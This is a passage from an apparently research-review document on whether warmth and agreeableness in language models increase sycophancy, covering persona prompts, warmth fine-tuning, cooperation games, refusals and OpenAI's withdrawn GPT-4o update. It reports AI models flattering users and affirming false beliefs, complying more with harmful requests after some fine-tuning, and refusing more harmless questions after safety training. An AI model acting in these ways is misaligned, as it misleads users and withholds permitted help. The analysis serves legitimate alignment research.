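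An overall sycophancy score can hide these differences. Suppose half of a test's questions concern facts and half concern personal choices, and a model yields at the average rates Yang and colleagues found. Its score will be about 39%. If warmth training raises its endorsement of personal choices from 77% to 87% and leaves its answers about facts unchanged, the score will rise by five points even though it is no more likely to accept a false claim. A company with a health-advice chatbot would need to score the two halves separately.

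## Prompting a model to play an agreeable person

Before paying for warmth training, a company could prompt its existing chatbot to play a warm person and check whether it gives in more often. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) describes other ways to give a model a personality, including further training, editing its weights and altering its activations. A persona prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so it can show what the model already associates with an agreeable character.

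The wording of the prompt matters, though. Telling a model "you avoid conflict" is practically an order to give way, so any extra yielding may only show that the model follows instructions. If the model yields more when told "you are kind", it probably associates kindness with yielding.

### Agreeable and disagreeable characters

For *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote short descriptions of 275 characters, such as a therapist who helps victims of domestic abuse and a private equity partner who strips failing companies of their assets. They had 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters rate every character's agreeableness, rather than assigning labels themselves. The models used a 40-item questionnaire with half the items reverse-keyed.

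Each model then played each character and responded to 4,950 opinions from users who asked for agreement, for example with "Don't you agree?" Agreement scored 1, disagreement 0, and partial agreement or partial disagreement 0.5.

In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable characters had higher scores, with correlations ranging from 0.22 in MiniCPM4 8B to 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. Even a modest effect can produce a correlation as high as Llama's, because averaging over thousands of prompts removes most of the random error. Llama's average score was 9.1% for the more agreeable half of the characters and 1.0% for the rest. Some of this difference may come from softer disagreement rather than agreement. The score would also have risen by eight points if the agreeable characters had only changed 16% of their answers from "disagree" to "partially disagree".

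The other four models are weaker counterexamples than they seem. Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything, whichever character it played. Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B had weak negative correlations, but they rated the characters as almost equally agreeable, so they may not have recognised the differences. GPT-OSS 20B distinguished between the characters and had a correlation of −0.475. But its average score was 39.5% for the more agreeable half of the characters and 41.0% for the less agreeable half, so agreeableness made almost no practical difference.

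The characters also differ in much more than agreeableness. A therapist and a private equity partner probably have different views on wealth and health care, and either might agree with a user because they hold the same view.

All nine models with a positive correlation agreed with users more as a generic assistant, with no character to play, than when playing even the more agreeable half of the characters. Llama's score as a generic assistant was 36%, about four times its score for the more agreeable characters. Shah and colleagues suggest that a persona anchors the model's behaviour. Characters with definite views may simply have more reasons to disagree.

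Ordinary assistants can be very agreeable without being prompted to be. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an assistant with no persona agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% to 79.9% of the time on questions about philosophy, politics and language research.

### Agreeable assistants and false claims

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Floor*, tested whether models agree with false claims rather than with opinions. In each run, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Amazon's Nova Lite a short persona prompt for one Big Five trait, a sceptical persona or no persona. The experiment had 1,800 runs across five kinds of task, but only 20 runs per persona and model measured sycophancy. In those runs, a user confidently stated something false, and the model either corrected the user or agreed.

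| Persona | Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed | Nova Lite agreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 30% |
| Agreeable | 15% | 35% |
| Conscientious | 15% | 40% |
| Neurotic | 20% | 45% |
| Open | 15% | 45% |
| Extraverted | 15% | 50% |
| Sceptical | 15% | 5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Claude's stronger alignment training keeps its sycophancy stable across personas, while Nova Lite lacks this protection. They also conclude that extraversion and openness do more harm than agreeableness.

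The evidence for ranking the traits is weak because each percentage is based on only 20 answers. The agreeable persona added one sycophantic answer to Nova Lite's total, and the extraverted persona added four. Even the larger increase, from 30% to 50%, was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The agreeable persona's rate of 7 in 20 has a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 59%.

Nova Lite was more sycophantic with each of the five Big Five personas than without one, but the average difference (43% against 30%) could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues put the probability of all five increases happening by chance at 3.1%. Their calculation treats the five comparisons as independent, but all of them use the same 20 answers without a persona. If Nova Lite happened to give unusually few sycophantic answers among those 20, every persona would appear to increase sycophancy.

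If extraversion does have a larger effect, the wording of the persona might explain it. The extraverted persona was bold and decisive and preferred action to deliberation, which could discourage a model from checking a claim.

The sceptical persona had the largest effect, reducing Nova Lite's sycophantic answers from six to one (p = 0.046). It also lowered the model's self-rated agreeableness from 4 to 1 on a five-point scale, whereas the agreeable persona could only raise it from 4 to 5. But the sceptical prompt also told the model not to accept claims at face value, an instruction a model could follow without associating it with any personality trait. The drop in sycophancy therefore may not be due to low agreeableness.

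### Changes in self-description and behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* reports persona experiments on 12 models, from Qwen2.5 1.5B to Llama 3.1 405B and including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model answered yes or no to a moral dilemma, then answered again with a user arguing for the opposite answer. The researchers measured sycophancy by how often the model changed its answer. Their agreeable personas were short lists of adjectives, such as "agreeable, supportive, compassionate", which they put into three prompt formats.

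They then tested how well a model's scores predicted whether it had an agreeable persona. The coefficient β is the change in the log-odds of a persona being present when a score rises by one standard deviation. For self-reported agreeableness, β was about 3.6 to 4.4, so a one-standard-deviation increase multiplied the odds by at least 37. For sycophancy, β was between −0.05 and 0.32, so the same increase multiplied the odds by at most 1.4. The effect on sycophancy was significant in only some formats, so the persona may have had a small effect that depended on the format.

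The change in self-description is unsurprising, because the adjectives in the prompt mean much the same as the statements in the questionnaire. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gap between self-description and behaviour. Personas made self-descriptions more stable in 75% of model-task combinations, but generally did not make them better predictors of behaviour, including sycophancy. Prompts that described a disposition also changed behaviour only slightly in the risk-taking tests of *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026).

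Prompts can change sycophancy when they target it directly. The more sycophantic personas in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* were less accurate when users pressured them, although their general knowledge was about the same. The weak results for agreeable personas therefore don't mean that prompts cannot affect sycophancy.

*The Personality Illusion* also includes a small test of whether correlations predict spillover between self-descriptions. Without personas, instruction-tuned models that reported more self-regulation tended to report more agreeableness too. But with a disciplined, goal-oriented persona, self-reported agreeableness was lower after adjusting for the other traits (β from −1.1 to −1.8). The correlation therefore predicted the wrong direction, although adjusting for other traits can itself reverse a sign.

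### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compares with an agreeable persona.

| Source | Comparison | Questions | Effect of agreeableness on sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Agreeable and disagreeable characters | Opinions | Higher in 9 of 13 models |
| Shah and colleagues | Agreeable characters and a generic assistant | Opinions | Lower in 9 of 13 models |
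| Zhang and colleagues | Agreeable persona and no persona | False claims | None in Claude, one more answer in 20 in Nova Lite |
| *The Personality Illusion* | Agreeable persona and default prompts | Moral dilemmas | Small and inconsistent |

Agreeableness is clearly associated with sycophancy only in the first row, where the comparison includes disagreeable characters. Compared with an ordinary assistant, an agreeable persona makes little difference to sycophancy or reduces it.

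*When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) offers a likely explanation. Developers already train models to be cooperative, so asking for more agreeableness in a prompt has little effect, while asking for a cold, harsh personality works against that training and has large effects. A company considering warmth training starts with an ordinary assistant, so the last three rows are more relevant to it than the first. Fine-tuning might still make a model more agreeable than a prompt can.

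The type of question probably matters as well. A model that recognises a false claim can correct it kindly, but it has no fact to appeal to when the claim is a matter of opinion. Yang and colleagues' results fit this, since the type of question predicted yielding far better than the model's identity did. The type of question doesn't explain the weak effect in *The Personality Illusion*, however, because moral dilemmas have no agreed answer either.

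Model size explains less. Shah and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and the effect of agreeableness. *The Personality Illusion* found that when models were given no persona, self-reported agreeableness was associated with less sycophancy in the six small models and more in the six large ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if agreeableness made small models especially easy to sway.

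Stronger alignment training could explain why Claude was more stable than Nova Lite, and perhaps why GPT-OSS 20B hardly changed. But Claude and Nova Lite also differ in other ways, and nobody separately measured how strong their alignment training was.

Zhang and colleagues found that persona effects in one model were almost uncorrelated with those in the other (0.006 across 35 combinations of persona and task). They infer that developers must test each model separately. The advice is sensible, but this correlation only weakly supports it. Most of the effects were small and came from only 20 runs, so random error could have hidden a real similarity.

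### Cooperation and exploitation

Agreeableness has a much clearer effect on cooperation. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each of ten rounds, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. The models played against simple programs, including one that always defected and another, tit-for-tat, that started by cooperating and then copied the model's previous move.

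The researchers first measured each model's Big Five scores with a questionnaire. The models scored about 4.3 out of 5 on agreeableness, compared with 3.7 for people. The researchers then gave each model its own scores in a prompt, sometimes with one score changed to 1 or 5.

With agreeableness set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, even with a program that always cooperated. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, while constant cooperation earns 30. Setting agreeableness to 5 had a smaller effect, which makes sense because the models' agreeableness scores were already close to 5. The other four traits generally mattered less.

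Just telling GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o their measured scores made them cooperate more with the program that always defected, so they earned fewer points. GPT-5 barely changed its behaviour towards that program but cooperated almost all the time with programs that rewarded cooperation. So an agreeable prompt doesn't necessarily make a newer model easy to exploit.

Sakai and colleagues argue that the models were not just matching the word "agreeableness" with cooperation, because the models adapted to their opponents. This argument is persuasive for GPT-5 with its ordinary scores. It is less persuasive when agreeableness was set to 1, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 then defected against every opponent.

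In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), groups of agents in a survival exercise reached consensus 90% of the time when prompted to be highly agreeable and 70% when prompted to be disagreeable. Extraversion made a larger difference, with consensus rates of 80% for high extraversion and 40% for low.

These results provide little evidence about suggestibility, because agreeableness includes cooperativeness by definition and a player can cooperate without accepting anything false. More cooperation does not necessarily mean less honesty. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) made models more agreeable by altering their activations, and the models became easier to exploit but lied less.

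### Refusing harmful requests

Persona prompts also affect which requests a model refuses. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (Cao, 2026) tested three small open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B) with prompts that assigned personality traits, ordinary jobs or adversarial roles. One prompt described the model as "extremely agreeable and always eager to please".

On harmful requests, the prompts changed a model's refusal rate by an average of 4.5 to 12.7 percentage points, depending on the model, and reversed 9% to 18% of individual decisions. The second range is higher because some prompts made a model refuse requests it had previously answered and answer others it had refused, and these changes partly cancel out in the overall rate. On harmless requests, the prompts reversed 11% to 21% of decisions.

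Prompts describing personality traits and ordinary jobs affected refusals, as did adversarial roles such as an AI with no restrictions. But the averages combine all three kinds of prompt and ignore the direction of each change, so they don't show that agreeableness makes a model more compliant with harmful requests. The phrase "always eager to please" also comes close to telling the model to comply. In the fake game show, more agreeable people gave stronger shocks. To test whether a more agreeable model would likewise comply more, researchers would need a prompt that describes a kind person without mentioning pleasing the user.

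## Fine-tuning models to be warm or agreeable

Anyone can check a persona prompt for instructions to please people. Fine-tuning uses thousands of example answers instead, and a habit of agreeing with users is harder to spot in them. The results therefore depend heavily on how researchers produce the warm answers.

### Making a model warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues started with about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. They filtered out unsuitable content and sampled equally from six kinds of request, such as factual questions, advice and requests that ChatGPT had refused. This gave them 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 answers. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite every answer to sound warmer while keeping its exact meaning and factual accuracy.

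The target style included expressions of empathy, words such as "we", informal phrasing and validating language. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten conversations to train five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o.

The researchers measured warmth by using GPT-2, a small older model, to estimate how much more likely an answer was after "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models after two passes. Human raters also found the new answers warmer.

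The models then answered 500 questions from each of TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine), plus 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. Some versions of each question added a sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model or the stakes. Others added a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London". GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human judgements.

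### Errors, false beliefs and sadness

The original models got between 4% and 35% of plain questions wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The table shows how the gap between warm and original models changed with the user's message.

| User's message | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
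|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Question and high or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Question and any emotion | 8.9 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and false belief | 11.0 |
| Question, false belief and emotion | 12.1 |

The average increase for plain questions is below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. The researchers also report that warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

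Much of the damage from training models to be warm is unrelated to yielding to the user's opinion. In an example from Rocher and colleagues, a user asked whether the Moon landings were real, without suggesting an answer. The original model said yes, while the warm one said that opinions differ.

To see how much warmth training increased yielding, we can subtract the gap on plain questions from the gap on questions with a false belief. The analysis that compares these conditions puts the plain gap at 6.8 points, which leaves

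11.0 − 6.8 ≈ 4 points

Even this may be too high. On plain questions, warmth training raised the log-odds of an error by 0.43. That increase would raise a 20% error rate by 8 percentage points, to 28%, but a 40% error rate by 11 points, to 51%. Both warm and original models made more errors when users expressed false beliefs, so the percentage-point gap between them would widen somewhat even if warmth training did not make models more sensitive to users' beliefs.

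Sadness widened the gap by 60%, but anger, happiness and closeness did not change it significantly. This difference is harder to explain as a general loss of accuracy. People often soften the truth for someone who is upset, and the models may have learned this from human writing.

Users stated the false belief in the question, so this result corresponds to Yield 1, for which the human forecast was little or no change. The experiment did not test cases where a user objects to an answer or keeps insisting.

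### What the cold models rule out

Warmth training probably didn't damage the general abilities of most of the models, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models gave shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877 for the originals, but adjusting for length only reduced the rise in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

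In the most informative control, the researchers trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Across the test conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models consistently had lower error rates than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons.

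If the choice of conversations or fine-tuning itself had caused the errors, the cold models should have made them too. This control is slightly weaker for GPT-4o. Its cold version was unstable in training, so the team used a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) than for the warm version. The open models used the same settings for both styles.

The warm answers included validating language by design, so they may have taught agreement along with friendliness. The results from the cold models therefore don't show that a warm tone alone caused the errors. For example, a rewrite could replace the opening "No, that isn't right" with "I can see why you'd think that!" and still give the same fact. But a model that learns the second opening may start by siding with the user and then keep agreeing, even when the user is wrong.

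Some rewrites may also have changed the content. The researchers compared 50 of the 3,667 rewrites, chosen at random, with the originals. If 2% of the rewrites, or about 73, had weakened a correction, a sample of that size would include none of them about 36% of the time.

The cold style could also have its own effects. Learning to be direct may make a model more willing to correct people, which would offset any harm from fine-tuning and exaggerate the difference between the warm and cold models. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. A neutral control, trained on the same conversations with ChatGPT's original answers, would help separate these effects.

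### Training on the original answers

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues ran this control on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek-R1 in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They built a larger version of the Oxford dataset, with 15,870 conversations, and trained each model on either the original answers or warm rewrites. The table shows their results averaged over the three models.

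| Test | Before training | Original answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, correct | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| TriviaQA, correct | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| MedQA, correct | 64% | 59% | 59% |
| Sycophancy test, non-sycophantic | 4.8% | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| Empathy in counselling, out of 5 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

Training on the original answers lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points on the first three tests, and training on the warm rewrites lowered it by no more than that. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is the mismatch between long ChatGPT conversations and short factual questions, though they accept that tone also affects some tasks.

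The new study seriously challenges the Oxford result on plain questions, but it challenges the result on false beliefs less strongly. Its models gave sycophantic answers about 95% of the time before training, which left little room for an increase. It also used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas the Oxford models wrote free answers and could hedge or end up agreeing with the user.

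The Oxford cold models may have lost so little accuracy because they had less training. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, so their models may have forgotten more. Or the Oxford models may have forgotten something too, but their direct style compensated for it. Only a neutral control on the original 1,617 conversations would distinguish between these explanations.

In a second experiment, the same team trained models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. This time, training on uniformly warm answers lowered scores little on most tests. The exception was MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states without pressure. Average honesty fell from 50% to 35% after training on uniformly warm answers, but was 52% after training on answers whose tone varied with the topic.

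This looks like a downside of warmth, but the results don't establish a consistent effect. In the first experiment, all three models scored higher on MASK after warm training than after neutral training. MASK comes closer to measuring yielding than a trivia test does, but there were only 125 questions, and the second dataset had no neutral version.

### Warmth without retraining

When Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions into a prompt, accuracy fell less than after fine-tuning, and less consistently. Accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in Qwen 32B and up to 12 in Llama 70B when the question contained a false belief. Forgetting cannot explain those losses, because prompting does not change a model's weights. However, the instructions themselves may have encouraged the models to validate the user.

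Shi and colleagues found that a similar prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's TriviaQA score from 73% to 62%. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long prompt also encouraged step-by-step reasoning. A warm prompt may therefore change accuracy for reasons other than warmth.

Reducing sycophancy can also reduce warmth. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with a prompt that told them to prioritise accuracy. Sycophancy fell in all eight, but seven became significantly more likely to respond coldly to users who needed some acknowledgement of their feelings. On a smaller set of conversations, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still had this side effect in two of four models. Warmth and sycophancy tend to change together in current models, at least under this kind of prompt.

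### Warmth and harmful requests

The fake game show results suggest that a warmer model might comply more with harmful requests, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no such change. Cheung and Yang (2026) report in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that warmth training weakens a model's resistance, though their results are more mixed than that suggests.

Another study followed the Oxford rewriting procedure to train four small models. Compliance with 300 harmful instructions rose above the original level in two of the four models, and compliance with a second set of 265 harmful prompts rose in one. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why their results disagree.

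| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Cheung and Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five, with 8 billion parameters or more | Four, with 3 to 8 billion parameters |
| Warm training data | 1,617 conversations | 3,231 short exchanges |
| Learning rate, open models | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |
| Passes through the data | 2 | Up to 5 |
| How they identified refusals | GPT-4o, checked against human judgements | Mainly by searching for typical refusal phrases |

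The second study used a learning rate 20 times higher, so training probably disturbed the models more, regardless of the tone it taught. The scoring could also mislead, because it searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and warmth training changes this kind of wording. Such a search can miss a refusal in friendlier words and can count a sympathetic apology as a refusal. One of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B, already complied with 94% of the harmful instructions, so its score could hardly rise.

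Other empathetic training data had inconsistent effects, which empathy alone can't explain. Mistral 7B's compliance rose from 60% to 88% after training on one set of everyday empathetic conversations, but fell to 44% after training on a set of emotional support conversations.

The researchers rewrote the users' messages to be sceptical, blunt and resistant to pressure, and the assistant's answers to be warm and calming, so the trained models learned to stay friendly with difficult people. Compliance fell below the original level in all four models, and the answers became warmer. This suggests that developers can make a model warmer without making it comply more. The experiment did not test low agreeableness in the models, although the paper's title might suggest that it did.

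The choice of low agreeableness was also somewhat circular, as Cheung and Yang acknowledge. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on ten sets of conversations, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and picked the set that gave the lowest compliance. They then used the same model and the same 300 instructions in the main experiments. The other three models provide better evidence. After correction for multiple tests, only one of their six comparisons with ordinary warmth training was significant with the rewritten ChatGPT conversations, while four of six were significant with the mental health conversations.

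### Training a model's self-description

In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained models on questionnaire statements instead of conversations. They used 66 statements describing low agreeableness, low conscientiousness or low emotional stability, such as "I insult people". The correct response was always "I do not agree with this statement".

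At each step, an algorithm looked for a small change to the model's activations that would make the model agree with the statement. Training then adjusted the weights so that the model disagreed despite that change. None of the statements concerned harmful requests, but after 30 steps Qwen3 8B complied with almost none of the direct harmful requests in a standard test. Mistral 7B's compliance fell from 79% to 33% after eight steps.

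The training covered three traits at once, and other versions of it also reduced compliance. This result is therefore not clear evidence that a more agreeable model refuses more, which would contradict the game show result. Compliance fell to 5% or less even when the researchers reversed the answers, so that the model had to agree with "I insult people", or assigned them at random. These versions badly damaged general ability, so some of the models may have become too impaired to give useful help. Training on consistent, relevant statements seems to have protected that ability, but compliance fell whether or not the model learned to describe itself as agreeable.

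The main version also refused more harmless questions that sound dangerous: 66%, up from 53%. A habit of saying "I do not agree" may have contributed to the increase. By comparison, the model refused 99% of these questions when a standard safety method was used to lower harmful compliance to a similar level.

Merzouk and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, which would have been a useful test because the pool of undesirable statements includes "I contradict others". A model that learns to reject that description might also become less willing to correct a user.

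### Questionnaires after fine-tuning

An earlier study compared the pattern of correlations directly. For Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, the aim was to give models realistic human personalities. They trained five "expert" models, one per Big Five trait, on 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with their authors' personality scores. To write a reply that was, say, highly agreeable, they combined the agreeableness expert with an ordinary model. For each possible next word,

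combined score = ordinary model's score + 0.5 × expert's score

and the reply continued with the word that had the highest combined score. This produced 100,000 short dialogues, with 10,000 for the high end and 10,000 for the low end of each trait.

The researchers then trained Llama 3 models on these dialogues with SFT or DPO and gave them personality questionnaires. They compared the correlations between the models' trait scores with the correlations found in about 619,000 people. The distance between the two tables of correlations, calculated as the square root of the summed squared differences, was 1.55 for SFT, 2.06 for DPO and 2.10 for prompting, where 0 would be a perfect match.

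SFT therefore came closest to the human pattern, but not very close. A table for five traits has 20 entries apart from the 1s on its diagonal, so a distance of 1.55 means a typical error of

1.55 / √20 ≈ 0.35

per correlation, compared with 0.47 for prompting. The Big Five correlations in the German survey ranged from only 0.08 to 0.37. That survey used a different questionnaire, but an error of 0.35 is clearly large enough to get many signs wrong.

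Even a perfect match would not have shown that the behaviours themselves change together. The researchers named the trait and its level in the prompt, both during training and when they gave the questionnaires. A model that has learned which descriptions people associate with "high agreeableness" could fill in the other scales to match without behaving that way in conversation. Li and colleagues raised a related concern that some of their prompts used the same words as the questionnaires. Other studies have found that models' self-descriptions often don't match their behaviour. In addition, none of the questionnaires here measured suggestibility.

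The same study also tested accuracy. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the original Llama 3 70B scored 58.6%. After SFT, the highly agreeable version scored 54.4% and the disagreeable one 51.6%. After DPO, the scores were 59.6% and 50.6%. The agreeable version scored higher than the disagreeable one both times, and it scored lower than the original model after SFT but not after DPO. The questions contained no false claims from a user, so the scores don't show whether either version would give in to one.

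### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company was trying to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective, but the model instead gave responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release ran from 24 to 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the company could see a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

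OpenAI changed several things at once, so its update can't be treated as a larger version of the Oxford experiment. The update included new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It also found that memory could increase sycophancy in some cases.

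The reward for user approval could be a common cause that made the model both warmer and more sycophantic. To isolate the effect of warmth, OpenAI would have had to train otherwise identical copies with and without the warmer style, and it doesn't report doing so.

OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the problem. The update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since said that it will add one that does.

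## Human trait correlations tested as a forecast of fine-tuning

Researchers have to shift one propensity at a time and measure all the others to separate the effects that OpenAI's update mixed together. The most direct test of the question is by Hunter and colleagues, who did this with 24 propensities in October 2026 and then checked whether human trait correlations could have predicted the results.

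### One propensity at a time

The 24 propensities include agreeableness, sycophancy, narcissism, honesty-humility, cooperation, power-seeking, caring about the user and compliance with harmful requests. Each has its own open-ended questions, 50 for training and at least 100 for testing. Every question has two reference answers, one that shows a lot of the propensity and one that shows little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of these answers.

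The team used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, which is an assistant, the base model it comes from, and a much larger assistant, Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They tried to raise each propensity in up to four ways:

- A system prompt told the model to show the propensity.
- Few-shot prompting put eight example questions and answers in the prompt.
- SFT trained the model on the 50 reference answers that showed a lot of the propensity.
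- GRPO rewarded the model's own answers for showing it, over at most 15 rounds of training.

System prompts only make sense for assistants, and the team tried few-shot prompting only on the two Qwen models. That leaves ten combinations of model and method, or 240 attempts. The team excluded the 24 attempts in which the target propensity barely moved.

They then scored the other 23 propensities and calculated each spillover, S(A → B), as the change in B's average log-odds divided by B's standard deviation. Suppose training towards narcissism raises the sycophancy score of every answer from 50 to 73 out of 100. The log-odds go from 0 to about 1, so if the standard deviation is 2, the spillover is 0.5. In most runs, the average effect on the other propensities was much smaller than the effect on the target, with a median ratio of 0.27.

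GPT-5.6-luna graded all the answers. A second model, Claude Haiku 5.5, regraded 1,200 of them and largely agreed (Spearman's rank correlation ρ = 0.92). Human raters made only spot checks. Both models could make the same mistake, such as reading a boastful tone as a sign of narcissism, power-seeking and sycophancy alike. The three would then seem to change together when only the tone had changed.

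The team also ran each combination only once, so chance could have strongly affected any single spillover figure. The overall patterns are more trustworthy because they were similar across models.

### From human correlations to a forecast

The human-based forecast started from a written summary of personality research. The summary matched the propensities with human traits and listed correlations that might carry over, such as the one of about −0.40 between Honesty-Humility and narcissism. Claude Opus 5.5 received this summary and had to predict every spillover without seeing any results.

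The summary listed 27 pairs of propensities from the final set, one of them twice, out of 276 possible pairs. To fill in the rest, Claude gave each propensity loadings on six factors, which are numbers for how strongly it goes with each factor. The factors were dark traits (the opposite of Honesty-Humility), rule-following, neuroticism, openness, agreeableness and self-enhancement. The forecast for each pair was

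forecast(A → B) = 0.8 × cos(ℓA, ℓB) × rA × rB

The lists ℓA and ℓB contain the two propensities' factor loadings. Their cosine is 1 if the loadings are in the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites. The weights rA and rB are below 1 for propensities with no close human equivalent, such as sycophancy.

Here is an example with invented loadings on just two factors. Agreeableness loads −0.6 on dark traits and 0.8 on agreeableness, and sycophancy loads 0.3 and 0.4. The cosine is the sum of the products divided by the lengths of the two lists, which are 1 and 0.5:

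cos = (−0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4) / (1 × 0.5) = 0.28

With weights of 1 for agreeableness and 0.7 for sycophancy, the forecast is

0.8 × 0.28 × 1 × 0.7 ≈ 0.16

Training towards agreeableness should therefore make the model slightly more sycophantic. But the forecast changes to −0.34 (from a cosine of −0.6) if sycophancy loads only on dark traits, and to 0.45 if it loads only on agreeableness. The sign therefore depends on which traits the forecaster thinks sycophancy loads on. In the summary, the prediction for sycophancy and caring about the user is "mixed".

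Neither agreeableness nor cooperation appears in any of the 27 pairs. Claude reused some arguments about agreeableness from propensities the team had dropped, but its forecasts for both traits still depended heavily on its own judgement. Claude could also read the test questions and grading instructions. The experiment therefore tested one model's interpretation of human psychology, and a table of measured correlations might forecast the results better or worse.

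### How the forecasts compared

The table shows how well different forecasts ranked the spillovers from SFT.

| Forecast | ρ | What a forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|
| Same training on other models | 0.71 | Training runs on another model |
| System prompts | 0.58 | One prompt per propensity |
| Drift | 0.58 | Other training runs on the same model |
| Claude's guess, with no theory supplied | 0.35 | Descriptions of the tests |
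| Neutral training | 0.34 | A few training runs |
| Human correlations | 0.32 | Personality research and Claude |
| The model's own predictions | 0.24 | The model itself |
| Spillover in the opposite direction | 0.18 | Training runs towards the other propensity |

The human-based forecast did better than chance, and it improved to 0.41 on the pairs with the strongest human correlations. We would expect this if some of the structure of human traits carries over to language models. But Claude did slightly better without any theory, so the summary of human research added nothing to what Claude could already guess. We can't conclude much from this comparison about whether human psychology is useful, because Claude already knows a lot of it.

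The system prompt result is probably the most useful one for a company. The company can prompt a model for the trait it wants, measure the model's other behaviours, and get a much better forecast than personality research provides, without paying for any training. The figure comes from only two models because the base model had no system prompt runs.

Hunter and colleagues describe the human-based forecast as capturing "roughly half the predictable signal", which compares 0.32 with a benchmark of 0.69. The ratio of the two correlations is 0.46, so the phrase is fair in that sense. But many readers will take it to mean half of the variance that anyone could predict. For that we have to square both numbers:

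0.32² / 0.69² ≈ 0.22

Measured by the squared correlation, the forecast explains about a fifth of the variance. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* calls squaring correlations misleading and argues that even small correlations can have consequences that add up. Reporting either the correlation or its square is defensible if the writer says which one it is.

The benchmark may also be too low. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* explains this problem for brain scans. Even a perfect forecast can't predict random error, so its highest correlation with noisy data is the square root of the share of the data's variance that isn't random error. If 0.69 is the correlation between two equally noisy versions of the same pattern, that share is 0.69 and the limit is √0.69, or about 0.83. The human-based forecast would then explain about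 15% of the predictable variance.

### Drift

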